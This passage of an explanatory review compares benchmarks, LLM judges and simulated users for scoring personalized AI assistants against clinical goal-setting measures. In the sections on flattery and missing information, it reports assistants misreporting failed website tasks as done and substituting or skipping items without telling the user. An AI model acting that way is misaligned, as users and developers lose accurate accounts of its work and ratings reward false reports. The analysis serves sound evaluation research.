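The study can't show how common such regret is, because most people don't come back to tell the assistant how things turned out. It also didn't compare the same people's approval and regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case those users might approve just as much a month later.

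The opposite change is also possible. In Naveed and Fain's study, the participants who found the most accurate assistant less satisfying rated it straight after using it. They might have come to value its candour later, but they weren't asked again.

Waiting has its own drawback, since later ratings also reflect things the assistant didn't control. If Ana rates her booking as soon as she gets the confirmation, she may not have noticed that it is for the wrong branch. By the next morning she will know, but she may also mark the booking down because the noodles were cold. It would help to ask her then whether the place, time and number of seats were what she wanted, and to ask separately whether she enjoyed the evening.

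## How are personalized assistants scored today?

Developers can't wait for a real user's feedback every time they change an assistant, so most of their benchmarks use an invented person whose preferences the designers have written down. These benchmarks score the assistant's work against a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They differ mainly in how the assistant can find out what the person wants and in whether the invented person's opinion affects the score.

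### One task from start to finish

In iPrefBench, a fictional phone owner named Jordan Avery asks for a table somewhere nice for dinner tomorrow night, mentions being in the mood for Japanese food, and gives no other details.

The assistant works on a simulated iPhone with 26 made-up apps, which it operates by tapping, swiping and typing. It can read a log of what Jordan has done on the phone. It can't see the details of this dinner, which is for three people at half past seven, or Jordan's profile, a set of 92 facts and habits that the designers drew from the same log. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, who knows both and answers the assistant's questions but volunteers nothing.

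Ning and colleagues label each missing detail by whether the assistant can infer it from the log or can learn it only by asking. Jordan chooses a seat for every restaurant booking, and in an izakaya (a Japanese pub) usually chooses the bar, so the assistant should infer the seat. The assistant can't tell from the log how many people are coming tomorrow or when, so it has to ask.

The paper states its criteria for a similar request, the one about the usual restaurant. The same rules would give roughly this list for the Japanese dinner.

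| Criterion | Type | Source of the answer | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner reservation exists | Action | The request | Booked an izakaya | Pass |
| Seats at the bar | Personalization | The log | Left the seating as "no preference" | Fail |
| Three people | Personalization | Asking Jordan | Kept the app's default of two | Fail |
| 7:30 pm | Personalization | Asking Jordan | Took the first free slot, 7:00 | Fail |

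The assistant didn't ask Jordan any questions. It checked the confirmation page, concluded that everything matched the request, and booked. An LLM judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, then compares the screenshots with the profile and the hidden details and marks each criterion. On this list, the assistant would score 100% for action and 0% for personalization, and the task would fail. It would fail even if only the seats were wrong, because every criterion has to pass.

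That rule is harsh on long lists. Claude Opus 5, the best assistant in the main test, met roughly 79% of all criteria, and the average task has five. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got about

$$0.79^5 \approx 0.31$$

or 31% of tasks completely right. It managed 47.7%, which suggests that its mistakes clustered in certain tasks.

### Guessing and asking too much

An assistant can guess a hidden detail correctly by luck, so reviewers tried to choose details that differ from the app's defaults. For example, an assistant that accepts the default table for two will usually be wrong. This serves the same purpose as checking that a patient hasn't already reached the expected level before therapy starts.

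Ning and colleagues also score the questions themselves:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the assistant asked about}}{\text{all ask-only details}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the assistant asked about}}{\text{all requests for information it made}}$$

They sum each quantity over all tasks before dividing. For the Japanese dinner, an assistant that asks nothing learns neither of the two details it can get only by asking. If it asks about the time, the party size and the seats, it learns both, but one of its three requests counts as unnecessary because the log already contains the answer. Asking the same thing twice also lowers precision.

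By default, assistants ask too few questions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 44%, and about a third of its requests were unnecessary. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked only 11 questions in 130 tasks. The questions assistants did ask were nearly always clear and easy to answer, so their difficulty is in recognizing when to ask.

Excessive questions lower precision, but they don't stop a task from counting as a success. When Ning and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions in a separate step before starting work, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, the highest in the paper. It asked 1.37 questions per task instead of 0.24, and its precision fell from 60% to 43%.

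Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the person. Ben wants to hear from the assistant before it books anywhere but his usual place, so he might welcome the extra questions, while Ana, who has to pick up her children, might not. Precision also counts a request for confirmation as unnecessary if the log already contains the answer, even when the assistant is about to spend someone's money.

### Wants hidden in past behaviour

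In some benchmarks, the assistant can't ask the person what they prefer. For *ADAPTARENA*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) invented ten people with twelve kinds of preference each and had a language model browse the web as each of them. For example, when playing someone who prefers driving, the model looked up the driving time between two universities. The assistant being tested gets recordings like this one and a new task, such as finding the travel time between two other places. The task doesn't mention how the person likes to travel.

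Half of the 480 tasks depend on two preferences. Reviewers checked that each task is ambiguous without the recordings and has a clear answer once the assistant works out the relevant preferences, so a program can mark the result right or wrong without a judge.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best of six models, succeeded in 15.62% of tasks, compared with 7.71% when it had no recordings and 82.92% when the researchers told it the preference. The recordings do seem to contain the preference, because two people who looked at 60 of them identified it 86% of the time on average. But they didn't have to work out which recording was relevant to a new task. In the test, a simple search tool picked two recordings per task, and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, inferred the preference from them. The 15.62% therefore reflects this set-up at least as much as Gemini's ability to understand people.

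AdaptArena treats a person's preferences as fixed. If a woman who usually cycles wants the driving time today because she has a suitcase, the scoring program would mark the assistant wrong for giving it to her.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes preferences that change over time. It has 56 invented users with 2,286 preferences between them, and 819 tasks such as ordering food or booking a train. Each user's tasks come in order, with new conversations and app activity in between. One user, a teacher who likes fruit tea, remarks while ordering a drink that only the watermelon ones still taste refreshing. The assistant should remember this the next time she wants a fruit tea. She also asks whether pearl cream really contains pearls, and the assistant should not infer a preference from that question.

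Other preferences depend on circumstances. One user drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and asks for a coffee before a meeting without mentioning when the meeting is. The assistant has to notice that the time matters and ask for it. Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalized tasks and 27.4 on tasks that left out a detail like this.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, an average of 0.503 over four attempts at each task. It succeeded at least once in 66% of tasks but all four times in only 34%, so a user could easily get a good result from a request one time and a bad one the next. Both this benchmark and AdaptArena tested older models than iPrefBench did, and newer ones may do better.

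VitaBench 2.0 is most restrictive in how it defines a correct order. The instructions for generating each task call for at least 40 products, exactly one of which is correct, and many of the others differ from it in a single respect. If the user tells the assistant that a later delivery or a smaller order is fine, the judge must still fail the criterion. The simulated user doesn't know its own preferences and gives answers like "you decide" when the assistant asks about them. These rules keep the simulated user from giving the answer away, but they also mean that a user's willingness to accept less doesn't affect the score.

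In *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), the evidence is even harder to find, since a relevant exchange comes up only about once in 100 turns of conversation. In the main example, someone who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks for dinner, so the assistant should order something soft. Across 6,962 tasks, the best model working alone, GPT-5 mini, scored 70.1, and the researchers' own agent scored 81.9. These scores cover the quality of written answers as well as the details of orders, so they aren't comparable with those from VitaBench 2.0.

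When someone's behaviour changes, benchmark designers generally treat the later behaviour as the real preference. In iPrefBench, Jordan used to run in the morning but has cycled for the past month, so "my usual morning workout" means a bike ride, and an assistant that starts recording a run fails. Many people would still call running their usual workout after a month of cycling, and only they could say which they meant.

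### When the simulated user rates the result

Jordan answers questions but doesn't rate the assistant, whereas the simulated users in PersonaCUABench both reword web tasks and rate the results. Li and colleagues wrote 44 personas, four for each of 11 areas such as travel and health: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person with a deadline. After the assistant finishes, the persona who made the request rates its own satisfaction from 1 to 5. Separately, a judge or a program works out what share of the original task's requirements the assistant met. For tasks that change something on a website, the assistant gets either full credit or none.

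Average completion across nine models was 0.689 for the original instructions and 0.441 for the personas' versions. Qwen 3.8 27B and Grok 4.6 did best on the personas' versions, at about 0.50. Average satisfaction was 4.04 for the original instructions, 3.59 for experts and 3.10 for older adults.

The same work can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. One older user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the assistant to confirm a fixed price before it sent anything. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the task, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Another user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four requirements, but the user gave it 2 out of 5.

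A simulated user's rating can catch things that a fixed checker can't, if the language model playing the user reacts roughly as a person would. But these simulated users differ more in how they ask than in what they want. Each one receives the original instruction as a description of the outcome that would fully satisfy the task, and its profile mainly affects how it words the request. Ana and Ben, by contrast, differ in which restaurant they want as well as in how they ask.

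When a persona does add a wish of its own, following it can lower the assistant's score. Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. On website tasks with the original instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. An assistant that followed those constraints was in effect doing a different task from the one the program checked.

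### Rubrics learned from what someone has written

Designers wrote or approved all the criteria described so far. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead derive a rubric from each person's past writing, using product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A language model reads some of the person's texts and proposes criteria, each about one feature of style, structure or content. It then discards any criterion that those texts don't consistently meet. During training, the model earns a reward when another text by the same person fits the criteria better than other language models' imitations do.

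The score of a new text $y$ is the share of the $m$ criteria that it meets:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}(y \text{ meets } r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is one criterion, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For their main results, however, Qiu and colleagues count a text as passing only if it meets every criterion. The table shows how often texts passed under one version of their method.

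| Type of text | The person's own writing | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% |

The real author always scored higher than the imitations, but not by much. Either the imitations were very good or the criteria miss a lot of what makes the writing personal. When the researchers left the imitations out of the training, the model learned criteria that were far too easy to meet. Every genuine review passed, but so did at least 99.8% of each kind of imitation.

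The method also assumes that people want new texts to resemble their old ones. Someone who writes long, apologetic letters to her landlord may want an assistant so that the next one is short and firm. A criterion stays in the rubric only if it fits her past texts, so the rubric can't include anything that matters only for the new letter.

### Testing the models that do the scoring

A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and developers use those scores to train the system or to choose between several answers. If the scores don't reflect what a particular person wants, the system won't learn it from them. Personalized RewardBench tests whether a reward model's scores reflect this, using 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, the reward model should give the higher score to the answer that meets the user's criteria. Guessing would be right half the time.

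Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% correct on questions about art and entertainment, 75.5% on society and culture, and 75.9% on lifestyle. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote all the answers.

By default, Ma and colleagues don't give the reward model any information about the user, yet some models still beat chance. They suggest this is because personal criteria partly overlap with what nearly everyone likes. In line with this, their annotators gave the answers that met the personal criteria higher ratings for general quality, averaging at least 4.89 out of 5, compared with at most 4.72 for the others. Such a model can therefore often find the right answer by choosing the one with higher general quality, so a score of 76% is weak evidence of how well it understands individuals.

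Adding the user's raw history generally made the reward models perform worse, probably because their training hadn't included such material. When another model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria, the reward models did as well as they had with no history, and often better.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark help produce better answers. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlations were 0.26 when they used the reward model to choose between answers and 0.37 when they used it for training. Two older sets of personalized comparisons predicted answer quality less well, but correlations this low among only six models are too weak to rely on.

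### How the clinic would see it

| Method | Who decides what counts as success? | Fixed before the work? | Does partial success count? | Does it involve a real person's wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment scaling | Client and clinician | Yes | Yes, five levels | Yes |
| COPM | Client | The activities are, but not the standard | Yes, 1 to 10 | Yes |
| iPrefBench | Designers | Yes | Only in the secondary scores | No |
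| AdaptArena | Designers | Yes | No | No |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Designers | Yes | No, each criterion is necessary | No |
| PersonaCUABench | Designers for completion, a simulated user for satisfaction | Only for completion | Yes, except for completion of website actions | No |
| Learned rubrics | A model trained on people's writing | Yes | In the formula, but not in the main results | Indirectly |
| Personalized RewardBench | An earlier dataset's criteria for each user's question | Yes | No, it is a choice between two answers | Indirectly |

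In most benchmarks, somebody fixes the criteria before the work starts, as a clinical researcher would want. The iPrefBench team also took more care than is taken in many clinical trials. Experienced testers carried out each task in the simulator to check that it was possible and that the criteria described the right outcome.

The criteria are cruder than a goal attainment scale because each one in effect has only two levels, pass or fail. If Ana wants a table at half past five, a booking for six and a booking for the wrong day both fail, while a five-level scale might score them −1 and −2. A list of criteria also can't give extra credit for a result that is better than anyone specified, such as a table next to the play area that Ana didn't know about.

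However, nobody has to predict how well the assistant will do, so a cautious forecast can't inflate the score as it can in goal attainment scaling. A criterion that specifies three people at half past five is the same however good the assistant is.

Scoring by the share of criteria met brings back the problem of weights, though. If a designer splits "the right restaurant" into the right name and the right branch, the restaurant counts twice as much as the time. GAS lets clients indicate which goals matter most to them, but nobody could ask Jordan whether the time matters more than the seats. Under the rule that every criterion must pass, the answer wouldn't change the score anyway.

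A single right answer makes a score easy to calculate and reproduce, and lets researchers see exactly where an assistant went wrong. But to get one, designers have to remove much of what makes serving a real person difficult. When Jordan's log contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the iPrefBench reviewers changed the log until the preference was clear. Mixed evidence is normal in rehabilitation, where around a third of the problems that COPM clients prioritize in one interview are missing from the next. Jordan's hidden details are the same every time, and Jordan can't be equally happy with either of two restaurants, or see a booking and realize that it was the wrong thing to ask for.

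Even for the Japanese dinner, the right choice of seats is less clear than the criteria imply. The paper's evidence for bar seats is a set of earlier bookings, all for two people. This dinner is for three, who would have to sit in a row at a bar and might find it easier to talk at a table. An assistant that asked Jordan where to sit for this reason would lose points for an unnecessary question.

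## Do automated judges and simulated users agree with the real person?

When an LLM judge decides that the seats at Jordan's Japanese dinner are wrong, a person with the same profile and screenshots can check that decision. Jordan is fictional, so neither can ask Jordan. If they agree, the judge reads the profile as other outsiders do. There is much weaker evidence that a judge with a profile of Ana, a real person, would agree with Ana about her own dinner.

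Researchers rarely test whether automated judges and simulated users agree with the real person. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 personalization papers from a leading 2025 language-technology conference. Seventeen used LLM judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

### What high agreement shows

Ning and colleagues checked iPrefBench's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 recordings of assistants at work. Two annotators each marked 50 recordings on the same criteria as the judge. They agreed with the judge on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and, in 97.0% of cases, on whether the whole task had succeeded (kappa 0.94). Each recording had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, but 95.7% agreement leaves the judge little room for improvement.

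Agreement is this high partly because the question is narrow. The judge already has the right answer, such as three people at 7:30, and only has to check the screenshots to see whether the assistant entered it. The result is useful because it shows that a model can do this reliably. But if the designers wrongly assumed that Jordan would want bar seats for a party of three, the judge and the annotator would both fail the booking, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

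The simulated user passed a similar check. Of 89 answers it gave to assistants' questions, 86 stuck to the profile and the hidden details and covered exactly what the assistant had asked. In two of the three failures, the assistant asked something the designers hadn't planned for, so the model playing Jordan had to improvise an answer that a real person would know.

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) use GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on a benchmark called URS Bench. The judge reads a user profile and rates answers to open questions, such as requests for advice, from 1 to 10 on qualities that include user satisfaction. They report that its scores align closely with human ratings. But unless the human raters were the users themselves, they also had to guess what those users wanted. GPT-OSS-120B also extracted profiles and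 wrote training data for the systems it judged, so those systems may have learned its standard for a good personalized answer.

### Judges against the people they stand in for

Balepur and colleagues compared automated judges with real users. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher picks, proposes ways to tailor a report to that researcher, and then writes the report. It did well in automated tests. For example, a judge given a synthetic user's papers chose the tailored proposals over generic ones more than 90% of the time. But five real researchers who tried an early version liked about 60% of the tailored proposals and about 60% of the generic ones.

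In the main study, 21 computer science researchers brought their own papers and questions to 90-minute interviews. They made 1,044 judgments of the profiles, proposals and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of cases. Their complaints included nine common problems that the automated tests had missed. Some proposals were so specific that they would have excluded useful material, and some profiles described something true of one paper as true of the researcher.

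The researchers tested whether four LLM judges could predict these complaints. For each problem, they paired each output that a user had disliked for that reason with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one chosen because its style resembled that of the disliked output. The judges had the same context as the user, a definition of the problem and six worked examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output. Always answering "liked" would have been right 67% of the time, since users had liked two-thirds of the outputs. No judge did significantly better than that on any of the problems.

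This is a bad result for the judges, though not quite as bad as it sounds. Suppose a judge sees 100 disliked outputs and 200 liked ones. If it correctly flags 50 of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags 50 of the liked ones, it gets

$$\frac{50 + 150}{300} \approx 67\%$$

of its answers right, the same as a judge that flags nothing. But half of the outputs it flags are ones the user disliked, compared with a third overall, so a developer could still learn something from it. The tests were also small, because only about 280 of the judgments were unfavourable and these had to cover many kinds of problem. And choosing one liked output for its similar style made the task harder than ordinary use would be. Balepur and colleagues accept that another prompt, or a judge trained on more data, might do better.

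Better prompting would not fix some of the failures, because nothing the judge could read contained the reason for the complaint. Some users rejected a proposal because they doubted that the assistant could carry it out. Others rejected statements in their profile that were accurate but didn't matter to them. For example, a judge can check whether Ana eats at the noodle place every week, but it can't check whether that matters to her.

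Ratings that people have already given could make such tests easier to run. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses a model to turn a real person's film ratings into a profile and then judge which other films that person would like. The profile leaves out a fifth of each person's ratings, so researchers can check the model's judgments against them. Judging whether someone likes a film is simpler than judging whether a letter says what they meant, so a model that passed this test might still misjudge an assistant's work.

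### Outsiders often disagree with one another

Most other studies compare automated judges with human annotators who are not the users. These comparisons can reveal faults in a judge, but they can't show that it agrees with the user. The annotators also often disagree with each other.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used a language model to list facts about 47 people whose chatbot conversations are in a public collection, such as "user is a Java developer". They paired these people with 41 requests from another source and asked which facts should affect the answer. Three annotators each marked about 20% of the 3,969 fact-request pairs as relevant, while five language models marked 40–60%. In one case, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the explanation could "connect to creative processes".

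Agreement was highest among the five models (average kappa 0.60), lower among the annotators (0.43), and much lower between the models and the annotators (0.30). Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Ning and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced their judge with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but that mainly shows that the marking doesn't depend on one model.

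The 20% figure may not be correct. The instructions defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the answer in any way, and the models may have taken this more literally than the annotators did. The annotators were also outsiders judging requests that the 47 people had never made, so the judgments didn't concern anything a person actually wanted. The researchers had chosen these three annotators from seven, after dropping two whose answers were unlike the others'. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but in research on personal preferences an unusual answer may be sincere, and removing it makes people look more alike than they are.

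The same annotators then compared generic answers with answers tailored to the relevant facts. They rated 54.6% of the tailored answers no better than the generic ones, while every LLM judge rated the tailored answers more favourably. Several judges gave extra credit for explicitly mentioning a fact, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. Zhang and colleagues say the user should ideally be the judge.

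In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues had two annotators mark 990 results from 22 of the web tasks. The annotators recorded which requirements the assistant had met and separately rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they thought the user would be. The table shows how often each annotator's answers exactly matched the automated ratings.

| Automated rating | Exact agreement with each annotator | Kappa |
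|---|---|---|
| Judge: was the requirement met? | 86% and 88% | 0.72 and 0.75 |
| Judge: how well served was the user? | 49% and 58% | 0.52 and 0.60 |
| Simulated user: satisfaction on delivery | 38% and 37% | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Simulated user: satisfaction after seeing what changed | 32% and 36% | 0.33 and 0.30 |

Agreement is good on what the assistant did but much lower on how the user would feel about it, even though the kappas for satisfaction are weighted, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

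The annotators agreed better with the judge than with the simulated user. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators and the judge both saw the conversation from outside, while the simulated user rated the result against everything in its original instruction. On tasks that changed something on a website, the simulated user's rating was slightly better than the judge's at telling successes from failures, even though it agreed less with the annotators.

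On average, the simulated users' messages also clearly expressed only 15% of the profile aspects that Li and colleagues looked for, and in 11% of runs they contradicted at least one. About half of the contradictions came from simulated experts who asked for a brief answer even though their profiles called for every detail. Real experts may well do the same. A difference in a study they cite by Zhou and colleagues is more worrying. When 451 people took the place of simulated customers, the simulated customers turned out to be wordier and more polite than the people, and to give more complete information at the start. An assistant that does well with them might do worse with Ana, who types a six-word request in a hurry.

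*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) measured how often outsiders agree when guessing what someone else would like. Language models played customers who were looking for a hotel or restaurant and had a particular personality trait, such as extraversion. For each of 175 pairs of conversations, two annotators chose the assistant that the customer would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. The annotators gave the same answer for only 47.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.19). They agreed more often with two LLM judges, at 59.0% on average (kappa 0.34). Excluding ties, annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the judges 76.3% of the time.

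The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable proxies for human observers. Their figures are roughly what we would expect from a judge that always gives the more common opinion. Suppose each annotator departs from that opinion 24% of the time, independently of the other. An annotator would then agree with the judge 76% of the time, and two annotators would agree with each other

$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.64$$

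or 64% of the time, close to the observed 65.1%.

The judge is better than any single annotator if the departures are careless mistakes, but if they are real differences in taste, it is wrong about everyone whose taste is unusual, and adding more annotators would only confirm the common opinion. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because the customers were language models and no real person could say which conversation they preferred. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an observer's judgment of presumed satisfaction.

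### Is the person's own satisfaction enough?

Instead of using automated judges or simulated users, a developer could ask Ana to rate each booking. She knows what she wanted better than any judge does, but she may not know what the assistant did.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied how well satisfaction tracks success in customer service. AI agents helped simulated customers with shopping and airline problems, and a program decided whether each task had succeeded, mostly by checking the company's database. Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7, and 40 had average ratings high enough to count as satisfying. The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), almost the same rate as in all 150 (57.3%), so knowing that a conversation was satisfying didn't help predict whether the task had succeeded.

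With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could be anywhere from about 42% to 73%, so high ratings may still have been weakly linked to success or failure. But the other results also suggest that ratings were a poor guide to success. Across all 150 conversations, ratings and success had a weak negative correlation (−0.15), and ratings of clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness predicted success no better. In the most extreme example, a deliberately crippled agent stopped in the middle of the task, yet the conversation got an average rating of 4.6, the highest for any crippled version.

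These raters were judging conversations that simulated users had with the agent. A real customer would eventually notice that a refund never arrived and might then change their rating, as the shoppers in the RLHS experiment did when they learned what they had bought. Some of the mismatch may also be specific to customer service, where an agent has to follow the company's rules and a customer who is correctly refused a refund is unlikely to be pleased. A personal assistant, by contrast, works for the person who rates it. So the result is a reason for caution about ratings of a conversation, but it doesn't prove that Ana's opinion of her dinner booking would be worthless.

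The study also shows that a judge can pass the usual validation and still mislead. Two LLM judges agreed with the three people's ratings about as well as those people agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. The human ratings carried almost no information about success, so a judge that matched them perfectly would be equally uninformative about it, though most papers would report this level of agreement as strong evidence for the judges.

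Giving the judge more evidence helped far more. The researchers compared two sets of instructions on a larger collection of about 3,700 conversations. In one, the judge played a shopper and saw only the conversation, while in the other it played a supervisor and also saw the customer's goal and what the agent had done in the company's systems. The last column of the table gives the probability that a successful conversation gets a higher rating than a failed one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

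| Who rated | Failure rate when the rating was high | Failure rate overall | Success rated above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Judge as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Judge as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

Even the supervisor was better at coarse comparisons than fine ones. It ranked 25 versions of the agents in nearly the same order as the database checks did (correlation 0.94). But when two versions had success rates within ten percentage points of each other, it rated the worse one higher 31% of the time. Developers usually need the fine comparisons, because they want to know whether a small change has made a good assistant slightly better.

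Bodhwani and colleagues also found that judges give higher ratings to agents that run on related models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider on the seven-point scale for agents that ran on Claude. In iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 is the judge, the simulated user and one of the assistants being tested. This overlap poses less risk of bias because each criterion has a definite answer and a judge from another company gave nearly the same marks. The risk would be much greater if the judge had to rate how satisfied Jordan was.

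### Flattery and missing information

Ana could also be satisfied because the assistant was pleasant. The experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that many people prefer a sycophantic assistant. Asking the real person doesn't remove this bias, and may introduce it where a fixed checklist had kept it out.

The hotel and restaurant conversations suggest that tailoring can also make assistants less truthful even when nobody asks for flattery. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told some assistants the customer's personality trait and asked them to adapt to it. LLM judges thought customers would prefer these assistants to ones without that information in 57% of comparisons, and the reverse in 39%. The judges also gave them slightly lower average scores for truthfulness (4.54 versus 4.71 out of 5), which here meant making no claims that the conversation and search results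 didn't support.

The effect was much larger for customers whose trait was openness to new experiences, with the judges preferring the adapted assistant in 82% of comparisons. But its truthfulness score fell from 4.56 to 3.95. Perhaps it made the restaurants sound more interesting than its information justified. A customer reading about a lively atmosphere and an inventive menu would have no reason to give it a lower rating until they visited. No real customer rated these conversations, so the figures show how such a trade-off could arise but don't measure how often it does.

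An assistant can earn a rating it doesn't deserve without saying anything false. Suppose Ana asks for a restaurant table at a time that fits around her children's swimming lesson. The assistant can't open her calendar, so it books a table for 5:30 and tells her the booking is confirmed. This is true, and Ana will probably be satisfied until she realizes the lesson ends at six.

Ning and colleagues also saw that when the item Jordan wanted was unavailable, some assistants in iPrefBench chose a substitute or skipped the item without consulting Jordan. Someone who isn't told about a problem like this can't take it into account in a rating.

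PersonaCUABench suggests that a misleading report can lead simulated users to rate a failed task more highly. Li and colleagues examined 205 failed runs on tasks that should have changed something on a website, excluding those where the assistant had stopped because the user wanted it to. In 75 of them, the assistant's final message misreported what had happened. Simulated users gave these runs an average of 3.47 out of 5 and believed that 55% of the tasks were done, compared with 3.13 and 41% when the message was accurate.

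The misreported runs still got higher ratings after the simulated users saw what had changed on the website (2.63 versus 2.31), so the misleading message can't explain the whole gap. These runs may also have been less serious failures. But a developer who used the first ratings to choose or train an assistant would still be rewarding the runs that ended with a false report.

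## What would goal attainment scaling look like for an assistant?

Goal attainment scaling would avoid some of the problems with ratings, because it defines success before the work starts and lets an outsider check the result without relying on the assistant's own report. No published trial seems to have used it or the COPM to evaluate a general AI assistant. But researchers have used both measures for smart homes, robots and a mental health chatbot, and those studies show what a protocol for assistants would have to avoid.

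### Smart homes, a robot and a chatbot

In *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence*, Ding, Morris and colleagues (2025) gave smart speakers, automatic door openers and similar devices to 17 people who use powered wheelchairs. Occupational therapists helped them choose everyday tasks, wrote five-level scales with them and trained them to use the devices. Participants reached at least the expected level on 114 of 117 goals, and the top level, +2, on 99 of them. Their average T-score after training was 77.2. The highest possible T-score is 81.6 for someone with seven equally weighted goals, which is about the average number in this study.

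The participants benefited, since they reported going from needing help to managing alone on 95 of 127 tasks. But the expected levels must have been far too low, so the scores could hardly distinguish a good result from an excellent one. It may also be hard to write five levels for unlocking a door by voice, which people either can or can't do.

The scores also left out tasks that the technology couldn't help with. The team dropped 28 of the 155 tasks participants had named, for reasons such as a lack of suitable products. One dropped task was weighing oneself at home, which is hard to do in a powered wheelchair. An assistant could similarly raise its score by taking on only the requests it can handle.

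Tessa is a flowerpot-shaped robot that speaks reminders at set times. *Experiences of Persons With Executive Dysfunction in Disability Care* (van Dam, Gielissen and colleagues, 2022) followed 18 Tessa users who have trouble planning and organizing, most of them because of a brain injury. Each set one goal with a caregiver, such as drinking four glasses of water a day. By their own account, 11 had reached their goal after six weeks and 13 after three months.

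The researchers dropped the two levels above the goal because they didn't apply to most of the goals. That is reasonable for a goal like doing the dishes every evening, but it means the scores can't show that a goal was too easy. Of the five people who didn't reach their goal, two had withdrawn because Tessa irritated or stressed them, and three had missed reminders while they were out or in another part of the house. An assistant can be useless to someone if it interrupts them at the wrong time or in the wrong way.

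The COPM has a similar record. In *Evaluation of Treatment in the Smart Home IRIS* (Ocepek, Roberts and Vidmar, 2013), 59 people tried equipment in a demonstration flat in Slovenia, and their ratings of performance and satisfaction each rose by about four points. The study had no comparison group, and participants saw their old ratings before giving new ones. The aid they used most was a bath or shower seat, so the study provides little evidence about smart technology. In *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment*, six people with severe motor disabilities could control their household devices with their eyes for a week. All four who used the system improved, but the other two never used it, which an average for users alone would not show.

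*BCI move* used both measures for children learning to drive a wheelchair with brain signals. Therapists used the COPM to find out what each child wanted to do, then used GAS to write levels for the steps towards it. An evaluation of an assistant could use the two measures in the same way.

A study of Ash, a mental health chatbot, is probably the closest anyone has come to this with a language model. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 299 adults with depression or anxiety to name their three main goals and rate each for importance and difficulty. After six weeks, 62% of those who answered reported progress, 34% had fully achieved their goals and fewer than 5% reported no progress. Yet they classed 57% of participants as non-responders over ten weeks, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, social support and activity.

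The goals may have captured improvements that the questionnaires missed, or people may find it easy to report some progress. Written levels would have helped settle this, but Hull and colleagues don't describe any. Their study also had no control group, and all five researchers have financial ties to the company that makes Ash.

Two studies of general language models used something similar to GAS. *OnGoal* (2025) had people write an article with a model's help and, after each answer, rate from 1 to 5 whether it satisfied one of their goals, chosen at random. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) scored advice from 0, if it abandoned the goal the user stated, to 3, if it fully addressed it. Each level has a written description, but the descriptions are the same for everyone, so this scale couldn't show that an extra half-hour on a train matters a great deal to one passenger and not at all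 to another.

### A protocol for one train journey

The protocol below is an untested proposal. Suppose Ana has back pain and asks her assistant to book a Friday train to her mother's. The fastest train takes 3 hours 20 minutes.

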